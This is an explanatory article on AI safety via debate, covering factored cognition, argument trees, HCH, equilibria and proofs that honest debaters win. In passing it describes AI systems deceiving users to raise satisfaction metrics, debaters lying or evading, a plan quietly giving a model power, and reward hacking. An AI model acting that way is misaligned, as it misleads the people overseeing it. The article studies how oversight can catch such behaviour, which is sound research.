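# When AI debate rewards true arguments: factored cognition and argument trees that terminate

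## How AI debate works and what it is meant to achieve

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge who knows less than either of them, and the debater the judge picks earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a debater far more capable than its judge would still do best by telling the truth, since its opponent is just as capable and gains from exposing a falsehood. The method belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer inspect themselves.

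### Why the judge needs help

To train an AI system, a developer has to score its output and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. A short program can do the scoring for the board game Go. For labelling images or driving a car, a person can demonstrate the task or rate an attempt. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither approach works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot do such a task or take in enough of it to rate an attempt. The system could learn from the eventual results, but very slowly, because they take years to arrive.

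Developers then tend to fall back on a measure that usually correlates with what they want, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system under strong pressure to raise that number may learn to do so by deceiving users. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist would earn as much for lazy and wrong answers as for careful ones, as long as they sounded right.

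If a person cannot spot the flaw in an answer, an obvious fix is to add a second system that points it out. But the criticism may also have a flaw too subtle for the person to see, and so may the reply to the criticism. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this series, in which the two systems keep answering each other until the person judging has enough information to decide.

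Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, told Daniel Filan in an interview that the larger aim is to give an overseer access to everything the model knows. For example, if one copy of a model proposes a plan, and another copy can show the judge that the plan would quietly give the model a great deal of power, the developer can penalise the plan. Barnes also said that debate doesn't help with a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what a cliff is. She added that debate works poorly for knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb worked on all the data I saw", because the judge could check such a claim only by going through the data.

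### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question *q*.
2. Each debater states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements *s*₀, *s*₁, and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends only on winning, so that one side's gain is the other side's loss.

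The judge also needs an instruction, for example to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters are not assigned sides and may defend the same answer, so the rules force neither of them to lie. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and ignoring the rest, which would lose points in a competitive debate between students. *AI safety via debate* concedes that human judges may find this unintuitive, because someone who heard one moving point and one refuted point may still believe the moving one.

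Training repeats the game many times, usually through self-play, in which a single model argues both sides. As the model gets better at arguing, so does its opponent. People cannot judge every debate, so the developer collects some human verdicts, trains another model to predict them, and uses that model to judge most of the debates.

For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They polled the judge eight times per debate. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic only attacked the solver's answer and did not offer a rival one, which is a common simplification.

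After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answer. The transcripts matter mainly as a source of reward. Barnes told Filan that a win in a single debate is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser debated reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. The judge learns very little from a debate between two incompetent debaters.

### A dispute over code

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with software. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI system to write large pull requests (bundles of proposed changes to a program), but it would take people far too long to review each one carefully. One debater writes the pull request and the other reviews it.

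The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing what it does on that input, step by step, to the correct value. The reviewer then disputes a single step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), claiming that the library function does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented.

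At this point the judge can look up which version is running. This takes a minute and doesn't require understanding the pull request.

Each move in the exchange narrowed the dispute. When the reviewer attacked one function, it stopped contesting the others, and when it attacked one step of the trace, it stopped contesting the remaining steps. Suppose the pull request rests on ten functions, each function on ten steps and each step on ten facts. The judge would have to check a thousand facts to verify the whole pull request, but the debate narrows the dispute to one of them.

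That saving limits what the judge can conclude, and the limit depends on the outcome. If the version is different, the reviewer has found a real defect that the judge can see. If the version matches, the judge has learned only that this objection fails. To conclude that the whole pull request is sound, the judge must assume that the reviewer would have found a better objection if one existed. The final fact must also be something the judge can look up. *AI safety via debate* points out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

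### Subquestions, HCH and iterated amplification

The code dispute works because a large claim splits into smaller ones. Researchers call this decomposition, which means replacing a question with subquestions whose answers together settle it. Factored cognition is the idea that people can handle hard questions this way, and it came to debate from an older proposal by Christiano.

The ideal behind that proposal is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answering a question can pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who can pass subquestions to further copies, and so on without limit. In Barnes's example for Filan, the question is where to go on holiday. One copy looks up the price of flights, another the climates, and a third whether the passport is ready, and the person at the top puts the answers together. Nobody could build HCH, but it serves as a standard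 because it gives the answer a person would reach with vastly more time and help. Its supporters expect the whole system to share human aims, since every part of it is a human trying to answer well. Abram Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, is unsure about both HCH as an ideal and debate as a way of approximating it.

Iterated amplification is a training procedure that starts with a model weaker than HCH and moves it toward HCH. Christiano and colleagues write *H* for the human, *X* for the model in training and Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) for the two working together. To answer a question *Q*, the human asks the model a subquestion *Q*₁, gets its answer *A*₁, continues up to *Q*ₖ, and then composes a final answer *A*. The model trains on the pairs (*Q*, *A*), learning to give in one step the answer that the human reached with its help. The cycle then repeats with the improved model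 as assistant.

At first the model answers at random and the human does all the work. The model then learns the answers to simple questions, which lets the human answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too. A second model learns to imitate how the human splits questions and combines answers, which saves human time. In the 2018 experiments, the procedure learned five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and was at worst modestly slower than training a model on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

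Under amplification, the human must think of the right subquestions, and an independent copy of the model answers each one. In a debate, the debaters choose what to argue about and supply the subanswers, while the human only judges. *AI safety via debate* counts this as an advantage when useful subquestions are too hard for a person to find, or too numerous. In the holiday example, suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations and the judge can rank any two of them. Amplification by pairwise comparison needs a knockout tournament ten levels deep. A debate needs two moves, in which one debater names a place and the other names a better one if it exists. The drawback is that the debaters who supply the subanswers are trying to win.

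### The argument tree and the game tree

AI debate involves two different tree-like structures, which the literature sometimes conflates. Barnes distinguishes them in her conversation with Filan but says she thinks of them as closely related.

An argument tree shows how claims support one another. The top of the tree is a question and its answer. Below it are the subquestions and subanswers that support that answer, and each of those has its own support below it. A branch ends in a leaf, a claim that the judge can check without further argument. In the code example, the top claim is that the pull request works. The claims below it are about single functions and single steps, and one leaf is the claim that a particular library version is running. The reviewer's objections determine which branch the debate follows, but they are not part of the tree.

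A game tree shows every course a debate could take. Each point is a position, meaning everything both debaters have said so far, and each branch from it is something the next speaker could say, including bluffs, evasions and changes of subject. Each path ends in a verdict. If the developer doubles the length limit, the game tree grows enormously, but the argument for the pull request doesn't change.

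A single debate follows one path through the game tree. Irving and colleagues compare it to one game of Go between strong players. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single well-played game is evidence about which opening was better. Ideally, the path also follows one branch of the argument tree down to a leaf, which the judge can check. The basic rules don't guarantee this, and a dishonest debater gains if the path strays from that branch or time runs out before the debate reaches something checkable.

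### Equilibrium and optimal play

Whether debaters learn honesty depends on what the game rewards, which we can describe using game theory. A strategy specifies what a debater says in every position. *V*(*A*, *B*) is the average payoff to the first debater when the first and second debaters use strategies *A* and *B*, respectively. In a zero-sum game, the second debater's average payoff is −*V*(*A*, *B*). Payoffs that add up to 1, like the shares of judge votes above, create the same incentives.

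A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent. When each debater's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. For a pair (*A*\*, *B*\*) in a zero-sum game this means

*V*(*A*, *B*\*) ≤ *V*(*A*\*, *B*\*) ≤ *V*(*A*\*, *B*) for all strategies *A* and *B*.

The right-hand inequality matters most because it guarantees *A*\* at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. In this literature, "optimal play" means a strategy with this guarantee, which doesn't depend on luck or on mistakes by the other side. An honest equilibrium is one in which honest play is a best response for each debater whose honesty is at issue. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) connects this to training by arguing that developers have a reason to train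 by self-play if the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that is feasible to compute and earns it more than its opponent, whatever the opponent does.

The existence of an honest equilibrium does not guarantee that training will reach it. If the judge ignores the debate and tosses a coin, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, including the honest pair, and nothing in the rewards favors honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which a set of rules passes only if the answering debater is correct on almost all questions in every equilibrium.

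Real systems will reach only approximately optimal play, and *AI safety via debate* gives no proof that near-optimal play is near-honest. It also describes how training could cycle. Both debaters become honest, they lose the ability to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

### The bet

Everything so far depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. To apply this to code review, let *d* be the chance that the most persuasive faulty pull request survives the reviewer's best available attack, and *h* the chance that a correct one does. The reward favours correct code only if *h* is greater than *d*. If lies are easier to refute than to defend, *d* is below one half. An attack on correct code is also a kind of lie, which the coder has to refute, so by the same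 claim *h* is above one half.

One plausible reason to expect this is that a liar has to make every further statement fit the facts that the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one that does not fit. This reasoning assumes that the opponent can find the misfit and that the judge will recognise it. The 2018 paper contains a theorem about how much a limited judge can decide through debate, but the theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper describes the central claim as an empirical matter for human judges and real models.

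The evidence gives reason for caution. In free-form debates between people, Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of their case, even when the judges were clever and spent about an hour on a debate. *Debate update*, a later report on the same line of work, describes arguments that both debaters know to be wrong but in which neither can locate the error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments from October 2026 in which debate improved the verdicts of human judges but mostly brought no comparable gain when weaker language models judged.

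Barnes offered Filan a more basic reason for pursuing the idea anyway. If two evenly matched debaters argue a point and people do not lean even slightly towards the truth, it is hard to see what other method of oversight would work. That makes debate worth studying, though it may still fail. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues treat the method as dependent on assumptions that still need research. What must be true of the question, the debaters, the judge and the rules for honesty to be the winning strategy?

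## The strong and weak forms of the factored cognition hypothesis

A debate can settle a question only if the correct answer breaks down into claims that the judge can check. The factored cognition hypothesis is that answers do break down this way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished a strong form and a weak form in an exchange with Demski in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Debate needs only the weak form if the debaters are capable enough.

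### Two definitions

In the strong form, a human facing any question *Q* can either answer it correctly outright or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.

In the weak form, every question *Q* with a correct answer *A* has an argument tree for *A* that meets three conditions:

1. At each leaf, a human can verify that the answer given there is correct.
2. At every point above the leaves, a human can verify the answer on the assumption that the subanswers directly below it are correct.
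3. A human never verifies an incorrect answer when the subanswers below it are correct.

Under condition 2, the human checks only whether the subanswers would establish the answer if they were correct, not whether they are correct. The person at the top of a tree with a thousand leaves therefore reads only one answer and the few claims that support it.

Shah put condition 3 in brackets, but the definition would rule out very little without it. A judge who approves everything meets conditions 1 and 2 for any tree, and condition 3 excludes that judge. It also covers leaves, which have no subanswers below them, so a human never approves a false leaf. If a human approves a false answer higher up, at least one subanswer below it must be false.

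The strong form of the hypothesis requires people to think of the subquestions themselves, before they know the answer. The weak form requires only that a tree of subquestions exists and that people can recognise that it is sound when they see it.

### Multiplying 12 by 17

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, asks his readers to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads and write down every thought along the way. Few people see the answer at once. Most split the problem, and their work forms a small tree:

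- 12 × 17 = 204
  - 10 × 17 = 170
  - 2 × 17 = 34
  - 170 + 34 = 204

The three lower lines are leaves. They support the top line because 12 = 10 + 2, so 12 × 17 = 10 × 17 + 2 × 17.

To satisfy the strong form, a person who has only the question "what is 12 × 17?" must think of splitting 12 into 10 and 2, even though the number 10 isn't in the question. To satisfy the weak form, the person can receive the whole tree from someone else, including the answer 204, and must check the three leaves and whether they would give that answer. If the other party claims 214 instead and keeps the first two leaves, the last leaf has to become 170 + 34 = 214, and the person rejects it.

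The gap is small with arithmetic, because anyone who can check this split could probably have invented it. Harth's better example is the proof that there are infinitely many primes. It depends on a different question: given any finite set of primes, can we always construct a prime outside it? We can, by multiplying the primes in the set together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any prime in the set leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors all lie outside the set. For example, starting from 2 and 7, we get 15, whose prime factors are 3 and 5. Someone with school mathematics can check each of these steps, but Harth argues that many people who don't know the proof would never think to ask the question.

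### Which methods need which form

HCH requires the strong form. Each person in the HCH tree receives a question without its answer and has to decide what to ask next, so if nobody in the tree thinks of the question about finite sets of primes, the easy proof doesn't help. Iterated amplification also requires the strong form, because a human who chooses subquestions badly trains the model on bad answers.

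For debate, Shah assumes that the weak form holds and that the debaters are powerful enough to find the full tree. He treats the second assumption as equivalent to training having found the game's only equilibrium. The honest debater then has a simple strategy. If the claim in dispute is a leaf, the debater states the answer and tells the judge to check it. Otherwise the debater states the subquestions with their subanswers and says that the answer follows from them.

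Debate thus replaces an assumption about people with an assumption about AI systems. This seems better if AI systems keep improving while people stay as they are. But debate can then fail on a question even when a good argument tree exists, because the debaters may not find it.

### Searching for the tree

The weak form may seem to imply the strong one. If a checkable tree exists for the correct answer, a person could go through the possible trees, shortest first, and check each until one passes. By condition 3, no finite tree for a wrong answer can pass in full, so the first tree to pass would give the right answer. Shah raised this possibility in his reply to Demski and said that accepting it depends on how one thinks about computational budgets.

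The budget matters because finding the right tree can take far more work than checking it. Suppose a person can list 1,000 ways to split any question, each into two subquestions, and the tree we want is ten levels deep. The finished tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and a patient person could check them all. A debate follows a single branch, so it needs only ten splits. Someone who tries every split at every level reaches (1,000 × 2)¹⁰ questions at the bottom, or about 10³³. One more level would double the size of the finished tree but make the search 2,000 times larger.

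Amplification might be able to carry out searches of roughly this size. Shah has argued elsewhere that it could approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ people, or 10³⁰. If each person consults two others, the tree is only 99 levels deep, and each round of training adds about one level. He expects reasoning on that scale to look quite unlike one person's thinking, and he thinks something closer to brute force is feasible there. But the example above would need about 800 times as many people, even with the generous assumption that a good split always appears on a list of 1,000.

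The weak form therefore implies the strong form only for people with unlimited time, or for questions whose trees are easy to find. Even in mathematics, no one knows whether finding an argument is generally much harder than checking one, although most computer scientists believe it is.

### What "correct answer" means

Both definitions refer to correct answers, and much of the exchange between Shah and Demski was about what "correct" means. Demski's test case is the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose that the two men existed and met, that Plato ate fish that day, and that no argument of any length could establish this from the evidence we have.

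If "correct" simply means true, the correct answer is fish. No tree supports that answer, because no leaf about that lunch can be checked, and many other historical facts have the same problem. The weak form is then false, which Demski considered too clear to spend time on.

We could instead call an answer correct if HCH would give it. The people in HCH have no more evidence about the lunch than anyone else, so they would presumably say that nobody knows, or guess at a typical Greek meal. Fish would then not count as a correct answer, so it would no longer be a counterexample. But this definition also removes most of the weak form's content, because the questions and answers that people in HCH exchange already come close to being an argument tree. Demski was willing to assume only that the correct answers *include* those an ideal HCH would give.

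Shah proposed that a correct answer is what humans would justifiably believe after a long time to reflect. By this standard, the correct answer to the Plato question is that we can't tell from the information we have. If an opponent objects, the honest debater challenges the opponent to produce a better-supported answer, and the opponent fails. Shah also suggested a slightly different standard, the answer we would want from an AI system if we knew everything it knows. He noted that the two standards differ when a system knows something it cannot justify to people, and he set such cases aside.

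This reading fits the purpose of debate best, but it can require claims that the judge can't verify directly. For example, a tree showing that nobody can know what Plato ate must include the claim that no better-supported answer exists. As in the code dispute, the judge has to trust that the opponent would have found one if it existed. Another tree Shah proposed had some leaves that were true only if both sides played optimally. Demski similarly objected that a human can't verify optimal play, so those leaves don't meet condition 1.

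The remaining option is to count an answer as correct if it has an honest argument that gives a human enough information to be convinced. "Fish" fails this test, so the Plato case is again not a counterexample. But the hypothesis now covers only answers that already have convincing arguments, and adds that those arguments can take the form of a tree. Demski called this at best a much weakened version of factored cognition. Shah later acknowledged that he had used a definition of this kind for part of the exchange. Under his definition, an answer is honest if its supporting arguments eventually have no defeaters, which are replies that convince the judge the arguments fail. He agreed that this definition does not match how the world works.

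No definition of "correct" makes the weak form both substantive and true of every question. The weak form is more useful as a claim about a particular set of questions, such as whether a given program has a bug, with "correct" meaning what people would justifiably believe on reflection. Anyone relying on debate then has to establish the claim separately for each new kind of question.

### Finite trees and limited depth

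Shah's original wording does not require the tree to end, which makes the weak form trivially true. Someone could argue that Plato ate fish because it is true that Plato ate fish, which holds because it is true that it is true, and so on forever. Every step is valid, and condition 1 is met by default because the tree has no leaves. Every correct answer has a tree like this, including answers nobody could ever establish.

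Later in the exchange, Shah said the definition should probably require a finite tree. With that amendment, every branch ends in something a human can check, and the question about Plato's lunch again has no tree.

A finite tree can still be too deep for a debate's length limit. If the debate has time for only *N* steps down the tree, the hypothesis must instead be that every question in the set has a checkable tree for the correct answer with depth at most *N*. Shah wrote that this version is presumably not true if the set includes all questions.

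For example, suppose the judge can check one step of a computer's work, and the debaters disagree about the result of a long run. The honest debater can state what the machine's memory contained halfway through, which splits the run in half, and the debate moves to whichever half the opponent disputes. Each split halves the stretch in dispute, so twenty splits are enough for a run of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, but a run of two million steps needs another split. For any fixed *N*, some run is too long, unless someone finds a shortcut through the calculation.

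The limit on depth still allows very large trees, because they widen quickly. With ten claims under each one, as in the pull request, a tree of depth 20 has 10²⁰ leaves. Questions are unsuitable when their support forms a long chain that nobody can split at an intermediate step.

### Harth's formal version

Harth formalized these ideas, starting with explanations. An explanation of a statement *s* is a list of statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ plus the statement "*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ imply *s*". Because the list includes the implication, anyone who disputes *s* must dispute something on the list. The implication may itself need an explanation, as it often does in mathematics.

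A cognition space is a pair (*S*ₕ, *d*ₕ) for a particular human *h*. *S*ₕ is the set of everything *h* would regard as a statement, and *d*ₕ gives each statement a positive number for how hard *h* finds it to verify. A statement can be much harder to verify than to understand, as with "There are infinitely many primes." Harth sets the scale so that *h* can verify a statement exactly when its difficulty is at most 1.

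He then defines an idealised game called Ideal Debate:

1. The first debater answers the question and gives an explanation of the answer.
2. The second debater points to one statement in the explanation.
3. The first debater either explains that statement, in which case the second debater picks again from the new explanation, or ends the debate there.
4. When the debate ends, the judge tries to verify the last statement the second debater pointed to. The first debater wins if the judge succeeds.

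The first debater must end the game after finitely many moves. If the judge is unsure, the second debater wins, and 80% confidence counts as unsure. Both debaters are as powerful as possible, so they can search the entire space of explanations.

Suppose the first debater plans in advance how to explain each statement the opponent might pick. The plan forms a tree *T*, and the opponent chooses a path *p* through it. The difficulty of a path, *d*ₕ(*p*), is the difficulty of its final statement, since the judge verifies nothing else. The opponent looks for the hardest path, and the first debater looks for the tree whose hardest path is easiest. Harth's version of the hypothesis is that for each question in a given set,

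min<sub>*T*</sub> max<sub>*p*</sub> *d*ₕ(*p*) ≤ 1,

where *T* ranges over the trees for the correct answer and *p* over the paths through *T*.

Harth's hypothesis has an equivalent description that doesn't mention debaters. Let *D*₀ be the set of statements the human can verify directly. Let *D*₁ contain everything in *D*₀ plus every statement with an explanation made up entirely of statements from *D*₀. Let *D*₂ extend *D*₁ in the same way, and so on. Harth proves that the hypothesis holds for a set of questions exactly when every correct answer appears in one of these sets.

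The proof is by induction on tree depth. A statement is in *D*₀ exactly when a tree of depth 0 is enough, because the first debater can end the game at once. Suppose the statements in *D*ₖ are exactly those with a suitable tree of depth at most *k*. A statement new to *D*ₖ₊₁ has an explanation whose parts all lie in *D*ₖ, so each part has a tree of depth at most *k*, and joining those trees under the statement gives a tree of depth at most *k* + 1. Conversely, removing the root of a tree of depth *k* + 1 leaves a tree of depth at most *k* for each part of the explanation, so those parts are in *D*ₖ and the statement is in *D*ₖ₊₁.

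In the multiplication example, 10 × 17 = 170 is in *D*₀ for most people, and 12 × 17 = 204 enters at *D*₁. The stages also reflect both of Shah's amendments. Endless trees don't count, because every answer the theorem covers enters at some finite stage, and a debate limited to *N* steps can handle only the answers in *D*<sub>*N*</sub>.

Since *d*ₕ describes one person, a judge may be able to follow a tree that is too hard for another. Harth gives a short proof from linear algebra, split into seven claims. One of them is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which anyone who remembers school algebra can check without knowing what λ stands for. Another requires the judge to look up a theorem but not to understand why it is true. Harth counts only two of the seven as needing an explanation of concepts specific to the field. A judge without that background would need a deeper tree under those two claims.

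Harth's hypothesis corresponds to the first two of Shah's conditions but leaves out the third. It implies that the first debater can win by being honest, but leaves open whether the same debater could also win by lying. When he considers lies, he also assumes that any explanation of a false statement contains at least one false statement.

Harth also used the formalism to distinguish the strong and weak forms of the hypothesis. A true statement might have a million possible explanations, only one of which is easy to verify. In Ideal Debate, the first debater finds that explanation and wins, but a person with time to look at a hundred explanations chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Harth concluded that no single factored cognition hypothesis works for both Ideal Debate and HCH. For HCH, he could only state the hypothesis as the claim that HCH answers every question in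 the set correctly, because the human's own thinking is involved at every step and he saw no way to formalise it.

### Can people split hard problems?

Harth doubts that HCH would be superintelligent, even with its enormous staff. He thinks people make progress by alternating between asking and answering questions, and that understanding a problem better leads to better questions. If each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fraction *c*, then after *t* questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ. Someone in HCH gets excellent answers but has time for only a few, while someone who thinks alone for decades gets many poor ones.

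For example, suppose a person in HCH asks 60 questions in an hour, and each answer increases their understanding by 10%. By the end of the hour, their understanding has grown by a factor of about 300. A lone thinker who gains a thousandth as much per question needs some 57,000 questions to catch up, which takes about a week without sleep at ten seconds each. After that, the lone thinker understands more, because the person in HCH had to stop after an hour. This is a toy model, and real progress comes in jumps, but it explains why more helpers may not make up for less time. Harth adds that people in HCH lose part of what they learn whenever they have to write it down for someone else.

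John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, attacked the whole approach in 2022, in a post he described as a deliberately uncharitable rant that gave his intuitions rather than his considered view. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide up intellectual work. His example was a business owner who knows what the business needs and hires a lawyer, who knows the law, to draft a contract. Wentworth expects that an owner with legal expertise would write a much better contract than the two of them together. He sees no good general solution to this problem, though people have had strong financial reasons to find one for centuries. He also cited an experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which people working in short shifts struggled to solve programming puzzles together.

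Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as assembly-line work. But if a method relies on splitting everything, a single subproblem that can't be split may ruin the result. He also doesn't think good intentions would be enough to make HCH work. Somewhere in a huge tree, a person might ignore the question and send back a message claiming that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the message is persuasive enough, others pass it upwards whether or not it is true, and the larger the tree, the more persuasive the messages that reach the top.

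Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, replied that economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of organisations to people's differing interests, whereas the copies in HCH share the same aims and work for free. Wentworth answered that coordination is also hard for people who want the same thing, because they don't know each other's costs. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk, until they replaced the rules with a charge for each unit of risk.

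Shah argued instead that one AI model can play every role in the bureaucracy, so a developer can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and reuse it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each employee. He also thought the size of the tree might allow strategies that no human organisation could use. Wentworth accepted the point about reuse but said its supporters should then make it central to their proposals and test it on people. He rejected the point about size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

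The participants were mostly comparing intuitions, and nobody measured how well a group of identical, cooperative copies would do. Wentworth's examples count against the strong form, because employees have to discover how to divide a problem while they are working on it. They count much less against the weak form, where a capable debater supplies the division and the judge only checks it. Harth drew the same distinction. He found no argument that debate must fail in principle, and put the chance that it avoids fundamental problems at about 80%, though he noted that this figure includes cases where practical problems would stop debate first.

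One reply to Wentworth does bear on the weak form. An engineer described design projects in which ten people had to keep explaining their work to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. If the parts of a design affect each other this much, checking them separately may not be enough to show that the whole is sound. A debater could add a claim about every interaction. For 50 components, that means 1,225 claims about pairs and 19,600 about groups of three, which is manageable if the debate examines only one claim. The weak form fails if the case for the design rests on a judgement about all 50 components at once that no explanation can break into pieces a person can check.

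## Why an honest debater wins when a finite argument tree exists

In his exchange with Demski, Shah proved that an honest debater can always win if the correct answer has a finite argument tree and the debater can find it. The proof covers an unlimited debate in which the debaters take turns and the honest one speaks first.

### Shah's proof

Alice is the honest first debater, and Bob is her opponent. The question is *Q*, its correct answer is *A*, and *T* is a finite tree for *A* that meets the three conditions of the weak form.

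1. Alice states *A* and the subanswers directly below it in *T*, and claims that *A* follows from them.
2. Bob must dispute one of the subanswers or concede. If he concedes, Alice wins.
3. The disputed subanswer becomes the claim under debate. It has its own, shorter tree inside *T*, so Alice defends it in the same way, by stating the subanswers below it.
4. Every dispute moves the debate one level down. Since *T* is finite, Bob must eventually concede or dispute a leaf.
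5. The judge checks the leaf, finds that it is correct and rules for Alice.

Bob could also dispute that *A* follows from its subanswers. The judge can check that step directly, by the second condition of the weak form, and again rules for Alice.

Alice wins every debate by being honest, so honesty is a best response to anything Bob does. Once Alice has given the correct answer, Bob loses whatever he says, so he has no reason to prefer honest replies. Shah thought the developer could still use the system that plays first.

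Shah says a similar argument gives an honest debater at least an even chance of winning if both debaters answer at the same time. For example, if a coin decides whose argument the debate will examine, it picks the honest debater's argument half the time, and the honest debater then wins by the proof above. Honesty therefore wins at least 50% of debates, whatever happens in the other half. No strategy can guarantee more, because the rules treat the debaters identically. If some strategy guaranteed 60%, both debaters could use it, and they can't both win 60% of the time. Honesty is therefore optimal for each debater, and it is an equilibrium for both to be honest.

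### What happens to a liar

So far the argument shows only that an honest debater wins. If Alice could also win every debate with a false answer, the reward would not favour the true one.

Suppose Alice gives a false answer and the judge accepts that it would follow from her subanswers. By the third condition of the weak form, at least one of those subanswers is false. Bob disputes a false one, Alice has to support it with further subanswers, and at least one of those is false too. If Alice's tree ends, Bob reaches a false leaf, which the judge rejects.

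*AI safety via debate* illustrates this with counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims 173, with 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 upwards. The second figure should be 75, so Bob disputes it. Alice must now divide her 76 between the two halves of that range, which contain 38 and 37 primes, so at least one of her new figures is also wrong. After ten halvings, the dispute is about a single number, say 1,001, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge, who until now has only had to add pairs of numbers, divides 1,001 by 7 and gets 143, so Alice's claim is false.

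Had Alice said 172, Bob could have disputed any range he liked, and the last number would have turned out as she said.

Bob wins here because he can tell which half contains the extra prime. That is easy for a debater who can count primes, but some false arguments have flaws that neither debater can find, and others never reach a leaf.

### The premises

Shah's proof depends on five premises:

- The correct answer has a finite argument tree. Without one, Bob can keep disputing and no leaf ever settles the debate.
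- Alice can find the tree. Otherwise she may give the correct answer and lose because she can't support it.
- The judge approves correct leaves and never approves a false step. A judge who rejects correct leaves makes Alice lose when she is honest, and a judge who approves false steps lets her win by lying.
- Bob must dispute a subclaim or concede. Otherwise he can argue for a different answer by a separate route and never touch Alice's tree.
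- The debate is long enough to reach a leaf. Otherwise it stops at a claim the judge can't check, and the verdict is a guess.

A developer can't simply make the first three premises true, because they concern the question, the debaters and the judge. The fourth depends on the rules of the debate, which the developer can set. Barnes and colleagues adopted a rule for this after their free-form debates went badly. The debaters pick one claim, the next round deals only with that claim, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. *AI safety via debate* also penalises a debater who changes course. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska, Bob answers with Bali and Alice switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

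### P, NP and PSPACE

How hard a question can a debate of reasonable length settle? Irving, Christiano and Amodei answered this for an idealised judge, a computer program that runs in polynomial time. That means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as *n*² or *n*³. The answer involves three classes of yes-or-no problems:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a list is in alphabetical order.
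- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. An example is whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly 1,000. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes one sum.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Asking whether there are more than a given number of primes below some huge number is a problem of this kind, because a program can test one number after another and store only the running total.

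Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than the other two, but nobody has proved that it even differs from P.

*AI safety via debate* proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Shorter debates can solve fewer kinds of problems. In the table, *H* is the judge's program, *q* is the question, and *x* and *y* are statements by Alice and Bob.

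| Statements in the debate | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H* approves *q* | P |
| 1 | some *x* makes *H* approve | NP |
| 2 | some *x* makes *H* approve whatever *y* Bob gives | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number *n* | the same, with *n* alternating statements | Σₙ P |
| a number that grows polynomially with *q* | the same, with that many statements | PSPACE |

The proof uses a textbook result that turns any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula, meaning a statement built from "there is" and "for every". Here is a small one, in which each variable is either true or false:

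There is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* for which (*x* or *z*) holds and *y* differs from *z*.

Alice claims that the formula is true, so she chooses *x* and *z*. Bob tries to refute her by choosing *y*. Alice first makes *x* true, then Bob makes *y* true, and Alice makes *z* false. The judge puts in the values and sees that both parts hold, so Alice wins. If Bob had made *y* false, Alice would have made *z* true and still won.

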